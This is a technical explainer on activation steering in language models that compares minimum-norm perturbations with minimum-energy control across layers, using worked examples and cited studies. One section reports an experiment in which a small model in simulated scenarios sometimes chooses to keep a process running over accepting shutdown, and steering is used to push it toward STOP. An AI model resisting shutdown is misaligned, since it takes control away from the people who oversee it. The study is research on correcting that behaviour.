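# Is the smallest activation perturbation the right target when steering a language model?

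## What is activation steering, and how is the size of a perturbation measured?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, while leaving its weights unchanged. Usually, a researcher chooses a vector and adds it to the activations at one point in the computation. Researchers have used this to make models more truthful, less toxic or more likely to refuse requests, and one early demonstration made a model bring up weddings whatever the prompt was about.

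Many methods look for the smallest vector that produces the desired change, on the assumption that a small perturbation does little harm. Whether that is sensible depends on what the vector acts on and on what "small" means, which can be at least six different things.

### Inside the model

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It generates text by drawing one token from those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating.

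The computation starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama 3.1 8B. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the same model. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which works on each token position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write layer $l$ as

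$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat h_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + m_l$$

Both parts add their output to the vector. The running total $h$ is called the residual stream, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes as the transformer's main communication channel. Its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. After the last layer, the model normalizes the activation and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

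The "Norm" in those equations rescales a copy of the activation to a standard length before attention or the MLP processes it, leaving the length of the activation in the stream unchanged.

### The basic operation

Steering replaces an activation $h$ with

$$h \to h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is a number that sets the strength, and the product $\alpha v$ is the perturbation. Every later layer then works from the altered activation. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, write the same operation with a separate strength for every layer and token position, though many methods use one number throughout.

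The simplest way to get $v$ is to subtract one activation from another. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" and took the difference between the activations at one layer. Adding this vector changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2 XL raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

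A single pair of prompts brings its accidents of wording along with it, so most later work averages over many. In contrastive activation addition, the method that Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, puts through a long series of tests, the vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

For sycophancy, $N$ is 900. Each item is a question with two answers, one that agrees with the user's opinion and one that does not. The activations at those answers are $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$, and the steering vector is the difference between their means. The two sets need not come in pairs. Vogels and colleagues sort prompts by whether the model already shows the behavior and subtract one group's average from the other's.

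Averaging removes whatever the two sets have in common but keeps every systematic difference between them, including unintended ones such as topic or length. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by drawing about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics. The resulting vector, a concept's average minus the average over all concepts, pointed mostly along the topic (a cosine of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction), and its steering score fell by 46%.

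### The mathematics, with small numbers

Suppose an activation has only two entries, $h = (3, 4)$. Its norm, or Euclidean length, is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. The inner product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so the inner product of $h$ with $v = (0, 1)$ is $3 \times 0 + 4 \times 1 = 4$. When $v$ has length 1, as here, the inner product measures how far $h$ extends in the direction of $v$.

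A linear readout is the inner product of an activation with a fixed vector. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, compute this vector as the difference between the mean activations on, say, benign and toxic prompts, scaled to length 1. They treat the readout as the feature's strength. In the toy example, adding $2v$ moves the activation to $(3, 6)$ and raises the readout from 4 to 6.

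Layers are not linear, so a later activation is a complicated function of an earlier one. The Jacobian is the matrix that approximates such a function for small changes. Consider $F(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + x_2^2,\; 3x_2)$ near the point $(1, 2)$, where its Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 moves the output by $(0.1, 0)$. Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 moves it about five times as far, by roughly $(0.4, 0.3)$; the exact change is $(0.41, 0.3)$. Suppose the readout is the first number of the output. Its gain, the change in the readout per unit of perturbation norm, is then 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second. Two perturbations of equal norm can therefore have effects of very different sizes.

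The last two tools concern the output. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If the unsteered model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the steered model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. Identical distributions give zero. The divergence also depends on the order of the distributions, so swapping $p$ and $q$ here gives 0.37.

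Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens. If the model gives every token that actually comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Steering researchers use perplexity as a rough test of whether steering has damaged the model. Turner and colleagues found that their wedding vector lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings and left it much the same on other text.

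### Six meanings of "smallest"

Suppose the activation is $(3, 4)$ at each of ten token positions in one layer, and a researcher adds $\delta = (0, 2)$ at all ten.

| Measure of size | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute norm | $\lVert \delta \rVert$ | 2 |
| Relative norm | $\lVert \delta \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$ | 0.4 |
| Angle of rotation | angle between $h$ and $h + \delta$ | about 10° |
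| Control energy | sum of $\lVert \delta \rVert^2$ over all layers and tokens | 40 |
| Sites touched | number of layer-and-token positions with a perturbation | 10 |
| Change in output | KL divergence between the outputs before and after | depends on the model |

Which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the measure. If $\delta$ is instead $(1.2, 1.6)$, its norm is still 2, but it points the same way as $h$, so the angle drops to zero. Because each layer works on a normalized copy of the activation, the next attention step receives the same input as it would without the perturbation. The only effect is that whatever later layers add is smaller relative to the lengthened activation.

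Some researchers prefer to measure a perturbation by its angle. *Angular Steering* (2025) defines the whole intervention as a rotation in a two-dimensional plane. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses an angle between 0 and 180 degrees to compare methods whose strength settings can't otherwise be compared. There is good evidence that an activation's direction carries most of its meaning. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear probes (linear classifiers) to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models. The probes did almost as well when every activation was rescaled to length 1, while probes given only the length stayed near chance.

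The activation's length still mattered for text quality. When Aparin and Gaintseva held the angle fixed at their strongest setting and stretched the steered activation by 20%, perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8, with little change in how well the steering worked. This counts against minimizing the perturbation's length, because stretching lowered perplexity while making the perturbation longer. For an activation that starts at right angles to the concept, rotation alone to that setting needs a perturbation about 0.76 times as long as the original activation, and rotation with stretching needs about 0.85.

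Control energy is a sum of squared perturbation norms, so splitting a perturbation across layers lowers it. One perturbation of norm 4 has an energy of 16, while four perturbations of norm 1 at successive layers have a total energy of 4. Skifstad and colleagues borrow the idea from control engineering, treating each layer as a time step and penalizing a weighted sum of squared perturbations across all layers.

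Counting the sites steered, by contrast, favors few interventions. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered a random subset of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them at the same strength per token. For emotions, they had to steer about 70% of tokens to get three quarters of the effect. The best strength per token also rose as the number of steered tokens fell, so a perturbation that is small when measured by the number of tokens steered may be large when measured by the strength per token.

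Of the measures of size, only the change in output depends on what the model finally does. Raj measured this change as KL divergence on 48 prompts unrelated to the behavior being steered, then built random vectors that matched the learned vector in either KL divergence on those prompts or norm. The learned vectors moved the target behavior by about 12 percentage points on average, and both kinds of random vector moved it by almost nothing. A perturbation's size, by either measure, is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the target behavior.

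### Why equal lengths are not equal interventions

Residual-stream norms tend to grow from layer to layer, and the reason is mostly arithmetic. When a layer adds $a$ to the stream,

$$\lVert h + a \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\, h \cdot a + \lVert a \rVert^2$$

The last term is never negative, and the middle term is zero if $a$ is at right angles to $h$. So the stream gets longer unless layers systematically write against it, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains. The usual design doesn't reset the stream's length, since most current models normalize only the copies that go into each block, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out. Csordás and colleagues measured rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B, even though many layers in its first half write partly against the stream.

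Activation norms can rise steeply between nearby layers. In a model with 2 billion parameters, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a norm of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. A perturbation of norm 10 is therefore 13% of the activation's norm at layer 22 and 5% at layer 24. Norms also differ between tokens in the same layer, so Xenos and colleagues set the steering strength as a fraction of each token's norm.

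The differences between models are larger still, but *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that researchers conventionally report strengths in raw units. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (October 2026), Shi found a direction that separates moral questions framed around rules from those framed around consequences, scaled it to length 1, and added it at strength 60 in Qwen2.5 7B and strength 2 in Llama 3.1 8B. Shi chose 2 for Llama to match Qwen's ratio of strength to mean norm at the chosen layer, which is 0.14 (60 divided by about 430). In raw units, the two strengths differ by a factor of thirty.

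The two models responded in the same general way, which Shi takes as evidence that the ratio is what matters. That seems plausible, but the strength for Llama was set using the ratio, so the agreement shows only that the ratio carried over between these two models. Some other unit might work better. Shi also attributes Qwen's large norms to quantization, the storing of weights at reduced precision. But all the models in the study ran in the same 4-bit format, so quantization alone cannot explain why Qwen's norms differ so much from Llama's.

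Dividing by the activation norm makes perturbation sizes comparable, but perturbations of equal relative size can still have different effects. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model that handles images and text, found activation norms of roughly 244 to 391 at the layers of interest, while the differences between classes of input had norms of only 33 to 59. A strength of "one activation norm" would have been about seven times larger than those differences. *Look Before You Steer* already multiplied its strength settings by the local norm, yet steering that worked at layer 22 broke down at layer 24, which the paper attributes to the larger absolute push.

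Some evidence supports keeping perturbations small. Raj found that the loss in language modeling rose with relative norm across 56 steering settings, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But all of those vectors came from the same recipe, at different strengths. The minimum-norm rule, which picks the shortest perturbation that brings a readout to its target, also chooses between directions, and a shorter vector in a different direction may behave differently. A shorter vector is worth preferring only if shortness is a proxy for something people want from steering, such as little damage to the rest of the output, an effect that carries over to new prompts, or one that lasts as later layers and tokens act on it.

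## What does the minimum-norm rule compute, and why do researchers use it?

Given an activation $z$, a linear readout $v \cdot z$ and a target value $\beta$, the minimum-norm rule finds the perturbation $x$ that solves

$$\min_x \lVert x \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot (z + x) = \beta$$

The solution is

$$x = \frac{\beta - v \cdot z}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

Any perturbation has the form $x = cv + w$, with $w$ at right angles to $v$. The readout changes by $c\lVert v \rVert^2$ whatever $w$ is, so the target fixes $c$. The squared length is $c^2 \lVert v \rVert^2 + \lVert w \rVert^2$, so $w$ adds length without changing the readout, and the shortest perturbation that reaches the target has $w = 0$.

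Suppose the activation is $(3, 4)$ and the readout vector is $v = (2, 1)$. The readout is $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 4 = 10$. To lower it to 5, the rule adds $x = \frac{5 - 10}{5}(2, 1) = (-2, -1)$, which moves the activation to $(1, 3)$. This perturbation has a norm of about 2.24. Changing only the first number would require a perturbation of norm 2.5, and changing only the second would require one of norm 5.

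The solution's norm is the gap between the readout and the target, divided by $\lVert v \rVert$. Since $\lVert v \rVert$ is the most the readout can change per unit of perturbation, the rule always pushes in the direction to which the readout is most sensitive.

Every perturbation is the shortest one for some readout, namely the readout along the perturbation itself. Calling a vector "minimum-norm" therefore means little without an independent reason to care about $v$.

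### Methods that correct one activation at a time

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) built a steering method, LiSeCo, directly on this formula. At each layer they train a linear probe to predict an attribute of the text, such as its toxicity, and the user chooses an allowed range for the probe's score. As the model generates text, LiSeCo computes the score at each steered layer and changes the activation only if the score is out of range, moving it to the nearest point where the score is allowed.

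The probes turn a linear score $W \cdot z$ into a probability with the sigmoid function. To lower that probability to $p$, the method adds

$$\theta = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - W \cdot z}{\lVert W \rVert^2}\, W$$

which is the minimum-norm formula with $\beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In their main comparisons the upper limit was $p = 0.005$, which corresponds to a linear score of about −5.3. An activation that the probe rates at 50% has a linear score of 0, so it has to move a distance of $5.3 / \lVert W \rVert$.

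Cheng and Amo Alonso tested this on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. The probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity in the middle layers, above 80% for sentiment and nearly perfect for telling English from Spanish. After steering, the probe scores landed in the chosen range every time, as the algebra guarantees. Stricter limits made the text less toxic and less negative, but even the strictest did not completely remove toxicity or negativity. Switching from English to Spanish worked best. A separate classifier put the average probability that the text was Spanish at 0.99 for Llama and Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma.

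The method also kept perplexity close to that of the unsteered model, closer than prompting, Activation Transport or the prompt-pair vectors of Turner and colleagues did. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the small size of the perturbation helps, because the methods also differ in their directions, in the layers and tokens they steer, and in whether they leave some activations unchanged. A cleaner test would compare a shorter and a longer perturbation that reach the same probe score at the same layers.

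Skifstad and colleagues prove the same formula for a $v$ of length 1, where it reduces to $(\beta - v \cdot z)v$. Their $v$ is a difference of means, while LiSeCo's is a probe's weight vector. The two vectors can point in different directions even when both separate toxic from benign text well, and each then gives a different shortest perturbation. Skifstad and colleagues set the target at each layer to $\lambda\mu$, where $\mu$ is the distance between the two group means at that layer and $\lambda$ is a single number for the whole model. They use the result as the setpoint for a controller that plans across layers, rather than adding it directly.

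In May 2026, Jana, Mittal and Singh applied the rule to models that take images as well as text, in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*. These models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, and the paper found that LLaVA-1.5-7B does this more often when it attends weakly to the image. About 28% of the object words generated with the least image attention named something absent, compared with 9–12% of those generated with more.

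Their readout $h$ is the average attention score between the current token and the image's tokens, before the softmax. When $h$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, they add

$$\theta = \frac{\tau - h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $h$ with respect to the activation. Above the threshold they add nothing. There is no probe to train, since the readout comes from the model's own attention weights. The paper treats $h$ as exactly linear in the activation, but attention works on a normalized copy, so the formula is exact for that copy and only approximate for the residual stream.

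With the simplest decoding method, the share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 47.8% to 40.0%, while the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78.9% to 77.3%. On yes-or-no questions about which objects are present, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 83.6 to 86.4. Scores on general benchmarks mostly stayed steady, though the score on one set of open-ended questions dropped from 58.2 to 54.8.

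On a sample of 500 questions, the method steered an average of 13.5 of the 16 layers where it could act, so at the chosen threshold "only when needed" meant most of the time. When Jana and colleagues applied the correction only to the attention query, the share of captions that mentioned absent objects fell by 1.8 points, compared with 7.8 when they applied it to the whole activation. Because the current token's image attention depends only on its query, much of the benefit seems to come through the keys and values that later tokens use, which the readout doesn't measure.

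Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, replaces the formula with trial and error. In simulated scenarios, a small model chooses between STOP, which accepts a shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running. A classifier first checks whether the prompt is about a shutdown. If it is, and the model prefers KEEP, the policy tries perturbations of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the activation's norm, in that order. It keeps the first that passes three checks:

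- The preferred answer changes to STOP.
- The probability of KEEP falls.
- The two valid answers together keep at least half of the total probability and lose no more than 0.02 of it.

If none passes, the model's original answer stands.

All five perturbations use one fixed direction, which Davaripour derived from the gradient of the KEEP score minus the STOP score. For a single prompt, that gradient is the $v$ of the minimum-norm rule, at least for small changes. But Davaripour averaged the gradient over 24 training scenarios, so the resulting direction may not give the smallest perturbation for a particular prompt.

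The policy was the best of 160 candidates on the training scenarios, but it rarely found a perturbation to accept. It changed 2 of 39 eligible answers in validation and 2 of 84 on held-out scenarios. Three of the four changes needed the 20% perturbation, the largest allowed. In all four cases, the model already chose STOP when the options came in the opposite order, so these answers were probably already close to changing.

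No answer changed on the unrelated control tasks, but the classifier passed only 8 of the 96 held-out control scenarios to the steering stage, so steering had few chances to change an answer. One clear advantage of the design over LiSeCo is that it checks the model's answer before accepting a perturbation, instead of relying on a probe.

### Least change across a whole population

A steering vector usually serves a whole dataset rather than one activation. Several researchers have therefore asked for the least average change that makes one set of activations resemble another:

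- Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, remove a concept from activations so that no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess.
- Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, move one group of activations, such as those from toxic text, to match another group.
- Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost.

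All of them use only affine maps, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add a constant vector, but they don't all minimize the same quantity.

| Method | Quantity minimized | Requirement | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Mean squared change over all activations | Both groups end up with the same mean | Remove the concept's direction, after adjusting for correlations |
| Affine steering, means only | Mean squared change, moving only the source group | The source mean reaches the target mean | Add the difference in means |
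| Affine steering, means and covariances | Mean squared change, moving only the source group | The means and covariances both match | Stretch, then shift |
| Activation Transport (Linear-AcT) | Squared mismatch between moved source values and target values, paired in sorted order | A straight-line map for each coordinate | Rescale and shift each coordinate |

To bring one group's mean to the other's, the average perturbation must equal the difference between the means. The average squared length of a set of perturbations is never less than the squared length of their average, and the two are equal only when all the perturbations are the same. Adding the difference in means to every activation therefore gives the smallest average squared length. Many researchers were already steering this way, and Singh and colleagues present the result as a theoretical justification for the practice.

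Matching the covariances (how the entries vary and vary together) as well as the means adds a requirement, so it takes at least as much change as matching the means alone. It also reduced toxicity more when Singh and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt from GPT-2 Large and scored the most toxic one. The average score fell from 0.39 to 0.33 when they matched means, and to 0.29 when they matched covariances too. The text also became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 24.7 to 28.0 and then to 30.7. Each map makes the smallest change that meets its requirements, so minimality doesn't determine which is better. The choice depends on how much fluency a user would give up to reduce toxicity.

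LEACE shows that orthogonal projection, which earlier methods favored, doesn't always remove a concept with the least average change. Suppose a concept shifts only the first number in each activation, and the second number is correlated with the first. Orthogonal projection would set the first number to a constant. LEACE replaces the first number with its best linear prediction from the second, which keeps more of the original activation.

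LEACE's solution is also the same for every norm that comes from an inner product, including norms that weight some directions more heavily than others. This is because LEACE can choose each output coordinate separately, as the closest approximation to the original that is uncorrelated with the concept, and reweighting the coordinates doesn't change which approximation is closest. The single-activation rule's solution does depend on the norm. The rule only requires a weighted sum of the coordinates to reach $\beta$, so a change in one coordinate can replace a change in another, and the smallest perturbation depends on how heavily the norm weights each coordinate.

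Making the group means equal doesn't remove every trace of a concept. *LEACE* prevents linear classifiers from predicting the concept better than a constant would, but a nonlinear classifier may still succeed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score can still carry information about which of two examples belongs to which group, though the paper still uses LEACE as its main method for erasing a concept across a whole dataset.

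Activation Transport is designed mainly to match the target distribution, and it limits movement by how it pairs values. Suppose one coordinate takes the values 1, 2 and 3 on toxic text and 4, 6 and 8 on non-toxic text. Pairing them in sorted order gives the smallest mean squared change of any pairing, and the line $2a + 2$ fits the pairs exactly. Adding the difference in means, 4, would give 5, 6 and 7, which has the right average but too little spread. The line fits better than the shift but moves the values slightly more, with a mean squared change of about 16.7 compared with 16.

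A strength setting between 0 and 1 moves activations part of the way. Rodríguez and colleagues report that the method cut toxicity by a factor of up to 7.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 4.3 in Llama 3 8B, with little effect on perplexity or a general knowledge test.

### Why researchers want the smallest change

Researchers most often use the minimum-norm rule to preserve everything else the model does. Cheng and Amo Alonso treat closeness to the original activations as a proxy for text quality, and Jana and colleagues credit small corrections for their method's results on general benchmarks.

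The best evidence here for that view comes from erasure. Belrose and colleagues removed all linear part-of-speech information at every layer of seven language models, using either LEACE or an older method that ignores correlations between features. In LLaMA 7B, the language modeling loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with the older method. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. LEACE, which is designed to change activations less, did less damage in all seven models. Still, even LEACE left three of the four Pythia models predicting text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies.

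Belrose and colleagues have a scientific reason for limiting what erasure removes. An experimenter who erases a concept to measure how much a model relies on it will overestimate that reliance if the erasure also destroys other information.

Researchers also use the rule because a method with a target can leave an activation unchanged when no correction is needed, while a fixed vector changes every activation. In LiSeCo's tests, text that would have been harmless anyway kept about the same perplexity. Out of 3,000 questions, Jana and colleagues found 28 on which their method kept a correct "yes" that at least one always-on method turned into "no", though that count leaves out any questions where the reverse happened. This is an argument for using a threshold, which could be combined with a perturbation of any length.

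The formula is also convenient because it needs only a few vector operations, with no backward pass through the model and no search. Jana and colleagues kept 80% of the unsteered model's speed, while several rival methods run the model twice for each token. The solution is also unique, which gives Skifstad and colleagues a well-defined setpoint for their controller. These are good reasons to use the formula, but they don't show that it minimizes the right quantity.

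### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the readout is faithful, meaning that changing it changes the behavior it represents. Cheng and Amo Alonso state that it is sufficient for the probe to agree with the rest of the model, followed by the text scorer, on every possible activation, but they acknowledge that this rarely holds. When they moved from ordinary sentences to computer code, Gemma's average probability of Spanish fell from 0.91 to 0.29, while Llama's fell only to 0.89 and Mistral's to 0.93. Gemma often drifted into other Romance languages, such as Portuguese.

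The rule also weights movement equally in every direction. In the two-number example, it prefers $(-2, -1)$ to $(0, -5)$ because the first is shorter. If each unit of change in the first number did ten times as much harm as a unit in the second, the longer perturbation would do about a quarter as much harm as the shorter one.

The formula also treats each layer separately. Cheng and Amo Alonso first consider minimizing the control energy over all the steered layers, accounting for how each layer transforms its input. They drop the connection between layers because the full problem has no closed-form solution and solving it would slow generation. The resulting perturbation at each layer is the shortest for that layer, but the total across layers may not be the minimum.

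The choice of layers mattered a lot in their tests. Steering toward Spanish at a single layer gave an average probability of Spanish between 0.40 and 0.78, depending on the model and the layer. Steering from layer 8 onward raised it to between 0.92 and 0.99. Steering every layer worked about as well, but Mistral's perplexity climbed from 11.8 to 41.8, even though each perturbation was the shortest that satisfied its own probe. LEACE and Activation Transport address part of this problem by fitting each layer's map to activations that the earlier maps have already changed, but this does not account for what later layers will do.

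Finally, the rule only requires an activation to reach the target, so a corrected activation sits on the boundary of the allowed region, with no margin if a later layer pushes it back. Researchers can compensate by choosing a stricter target. LiSeCo's limit of 0.5%, for example, is far below the 50% at which its text scorer labels a passage toxic. Jana and colleagues multiplied their correction by factors from 0.3 to 1.5 and got the best F1 score at 1, but they had tuned the threshold on the same questions. These methods find the smallest change that reaches a target, but researchers choose that target by trial and error.

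## Is minimum norm the same thing as minimum energy in control theory?

The two are usually different. The minimum-norm rule finds the shortest perturbation that brings a readout to its target at one layer. Minimum-energy control finds the perturbations across all the steered layers that bring a readout at the end of the process to its target with the least total control energy, so it has to account for how each layer changes the perturbations made before it.

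Minimum norm and minimum energy give the same answer when only one layer is steered and the readout is the right one. When several layers are steered, the answers can be very different, and the plan that uses the least energy can move the final activation further than a plan that uses more energy.

### Layers as time steps

Control engineers describe a system by its state, a rule for how the state changes from one time step to the next, and an input that alters the state. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a language model this way by treating the activation as the state, each layer as one time step, and the perturbation as the input.

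Let $\delta z(k)$ be the difference that steering has made to the activation by step $k$. For small changes,

$$\delta z(k+1) = A(k)\,\delta z(k) + u(k)$$

where $A(k)$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$ and $u(k)$ is the perturbation that enters just after that layer. Steering starts from $\delta z(0) = 0$. Each perturbation then passes through every later layer, so after $N$ steps the total change is

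$$\delta z(N) = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \Phi(k)\,u(k), \qquad \Phi(k) = A(N-1)\cdots A(k+1)$$

No layer follows the last perturbation, so $\Phi(N-1)$ is the identity matrix $I$, which leaves a vector unchanged.

The control energy is $\sum_k \lVert u(k) \rVert^2$. Engineers try to keep it low because real motors and valves have limited output. de Andrade Silva (2025), in *From Controllability to Information*, describes limits on power, amplitude and frequency. Steering has no such limit, because adding a long vector to an activation takes no more computation than adding a short one. In a language model, low energy matters only if it is a proxy for something else, such as less damage to the text.

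### The cheapest way to change a final readout

Suppose we want to raise the final readout, $c \cdot z(N)$, by $\rho$. A perturbation $u(k)$ at step $k$ changes it by $c \cdot \Phi(k)u(k)$, which equals $(\Phi(k)^\top c) \cdot u(k)$. The vector $\Phi(k)^\top c$ is the gradient of the final readout with respect to the activation at step $k$, so a single backward pass can compute it.

The requirement is therefore

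$$\sum_k (\Phi(k)^\top c) \cdot u(k) = \rho$$

Now join all the perturbations end to end into one long vector. The control energy is the squared length of that vector, and the requirement fixes its inner product with another long vector, made of all the pulled-back readouts. This is the same problem that the minimum-norm rule solves at a single layer, and the same proof applies. The solution is

$$u(k) = \frac{\rho}{c^\top W c}\,\Phi(k)^\top c, \qquad W = \sum_k \Phi(k)\Phi(k)^\top$$

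and its energy is

$$E_{\min} = \frac{\rho^2}{c^\top W c}$$

Engineers call $W$ the controllability Gramian. Minimum-energy control minimizes the norm of all the perturbations taken together, subject to the final state reaching the target.

The solution pushes along the pulled-back readout at every layer, and the length of each push is proportional to the gain there. If a push at one layer affects the final readout three times as much as an equal push at another, the layer with the larger effect gets a push three times as long, which uses nine times the energy. Every layer with nonzero gain gets some push. Because energy grows with the square of length, a small push at a weak layer uses very little energy and allows slightly smaller pushes at the stronger layers.

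Changing the final state by exactly $x$, rather than only bringing a readout to a given value, takes at least $x^\top W^{-1} x$ of energy. de Andrade Silva states the continuous-time version, in which an integral replaces the sum, and notes that the directions requiring the most energy are those where $W$ has small eigenvalues. Pushes have little effect on the final state in these directions.

In many engineering problems, it isn't obvious that a state can be reached at all. In de Andrade Silva's main example, a weight on a spring, the input is a force that changes the weight's velocity directly but its position only through the velocity. Activation steering is easier because it can push every coordinate of the activation. The last injection alone adds $I$ to the Gramian $W$, so every eigenvalue of $W$ is at least 1 and any final change $x$ can be reached with energy at most $\lVert x \rVert^2$.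 In the linear model, every state is therefore reachable, and only the energy required varies. But a state being reachable doesn't mean the model will write sensible text from it.

### A two-layer example

Take an activation with two entries and two places to inject a perturbation, one before a layer and one after it. The layer's Jacobian is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

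so the layer triples any change in the first entry and halves any change in the second. The readout vector is $c = (1, 1)$, and the goal is to raise the final readout by $\rho = 1$.

After the layer, the most effective direction is $c$ itself. Before the layer, it is $A^\top c = (3, 0.5)$, because a push on the first entry will grow and a push on the second will shrink. The Gramian is

$$W = AA^\top + I = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

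which gives $c^\top W c = 11.25$ and a minimum energy of $1/11.25$, or about 0.089.

| Plan | Push before the layer | Push after the layer | Control energy | Norm of the final change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End only | none | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Start only | (0.324, 0.054) | none | 0.108 | 0.97 |
| Both, least energy | (0.267, 0.044) | (0.089, 0.089) | 0.089 | 0.90 |

All three plans raise the readout by exactly 1. Steering only before the layer takes about a fifth of the energy of steering only after it, because the layer amplifies the earlier perturbation's effect on the readout. The lowest-energy plan puts 82% of its energy before the layer and 18% after it.

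The last column ranks the plans differently. Steering only at the end uses the most energy and moves the final activation the least. This is no accident of the numbers. The end-only plan applies the minimum-norm rule to the final activation, so by definition no other plan can reach the target with a smaller final change. The least-energy plan produces the final change

$$\delta z(N) = \frac{\rho\,Wc}{c^\top W c}$$

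which leans toward whatever the layers amplify. In the example it is $(0.889, 0.111)$, almost all of it in the first entry, while the end-only plan changes both entries equally.

Less input can therefore mean more change downstream. The researchers described in the last section want steered activations to stay close to the originals, as a proxy for text quality. That aim is ambiguous when there are several layers, because larger pushes can leave the final activation closer to where it would have been than smaller pushes do. Neither the size of the pushes nor the change in the final activation measures damage to the text, and the linear calculation can't show which is the better proxy.

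### Where layer-by-layer steering departs from minimum energy

With a single injection point, the shortest perturbation is also the one with the least energy, as long as the readout at that point is the pulled-back one, $\Phi^\top c$. The start-only row of the table shows this case. Davaripour's shutdown experiment came close to it, since its direction came from the gradient of the model's final answer scores.

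The pulled-back readout describes which perturbations at the steered layer will change the result. Most steering methods instead use a vector that describes how two groups of activations differ at that layer, such as a linear probe's weights or a difference of means. The two vectors point in different directions when a feature is easy to detect at that layer but later layers make little use of it.

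The two-layer example shows how much extra energy this can use. Suppose a method uses $(1, 1)$ as its readout vector both before and after the layer, and tries to hold the readout exactly 1 above its unsteered value each time. Before the layer, it adds $(0.5, 0.5)$. The layer turns this into $(1.5, 0.25)$, which puts the readout 1.75 above its unsteered value, so the method adds $(-0.375, -0.375)$ to bring it back to 1. The total energy is 0.78, almost nine times the minimum, and more than a third of it comes from the second addition, which partly undoes the first. The final activation moves by 1.13, further than under any plan in the table.

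Most of the wasted energy comes from choosing the size of the first push by its effect on the readout before the layer rather than after it, and the direction accounts for the rest. If the method still pushed along $(1, 1)$ at both points but chose the two amounts for their joint effect on the final readout, it would need an energy of only 0.123.

Layer-by-layer steering also distributes energy inefficiently when layers shrink a perturbation. Suppose the layer halves both entries. The method again adds $(0.5, 0.5)$ before the layer, then adds $(0.25, 0.25)$ after it to make up the loss. The total energy is 0.625. Steering only after the layer would take 0.5, and the least-energy plan takes 0.4, with most of it used after the layer. The method uses more energy because its early target forces the readout up before the layer, though the readout only needs to be up after it.

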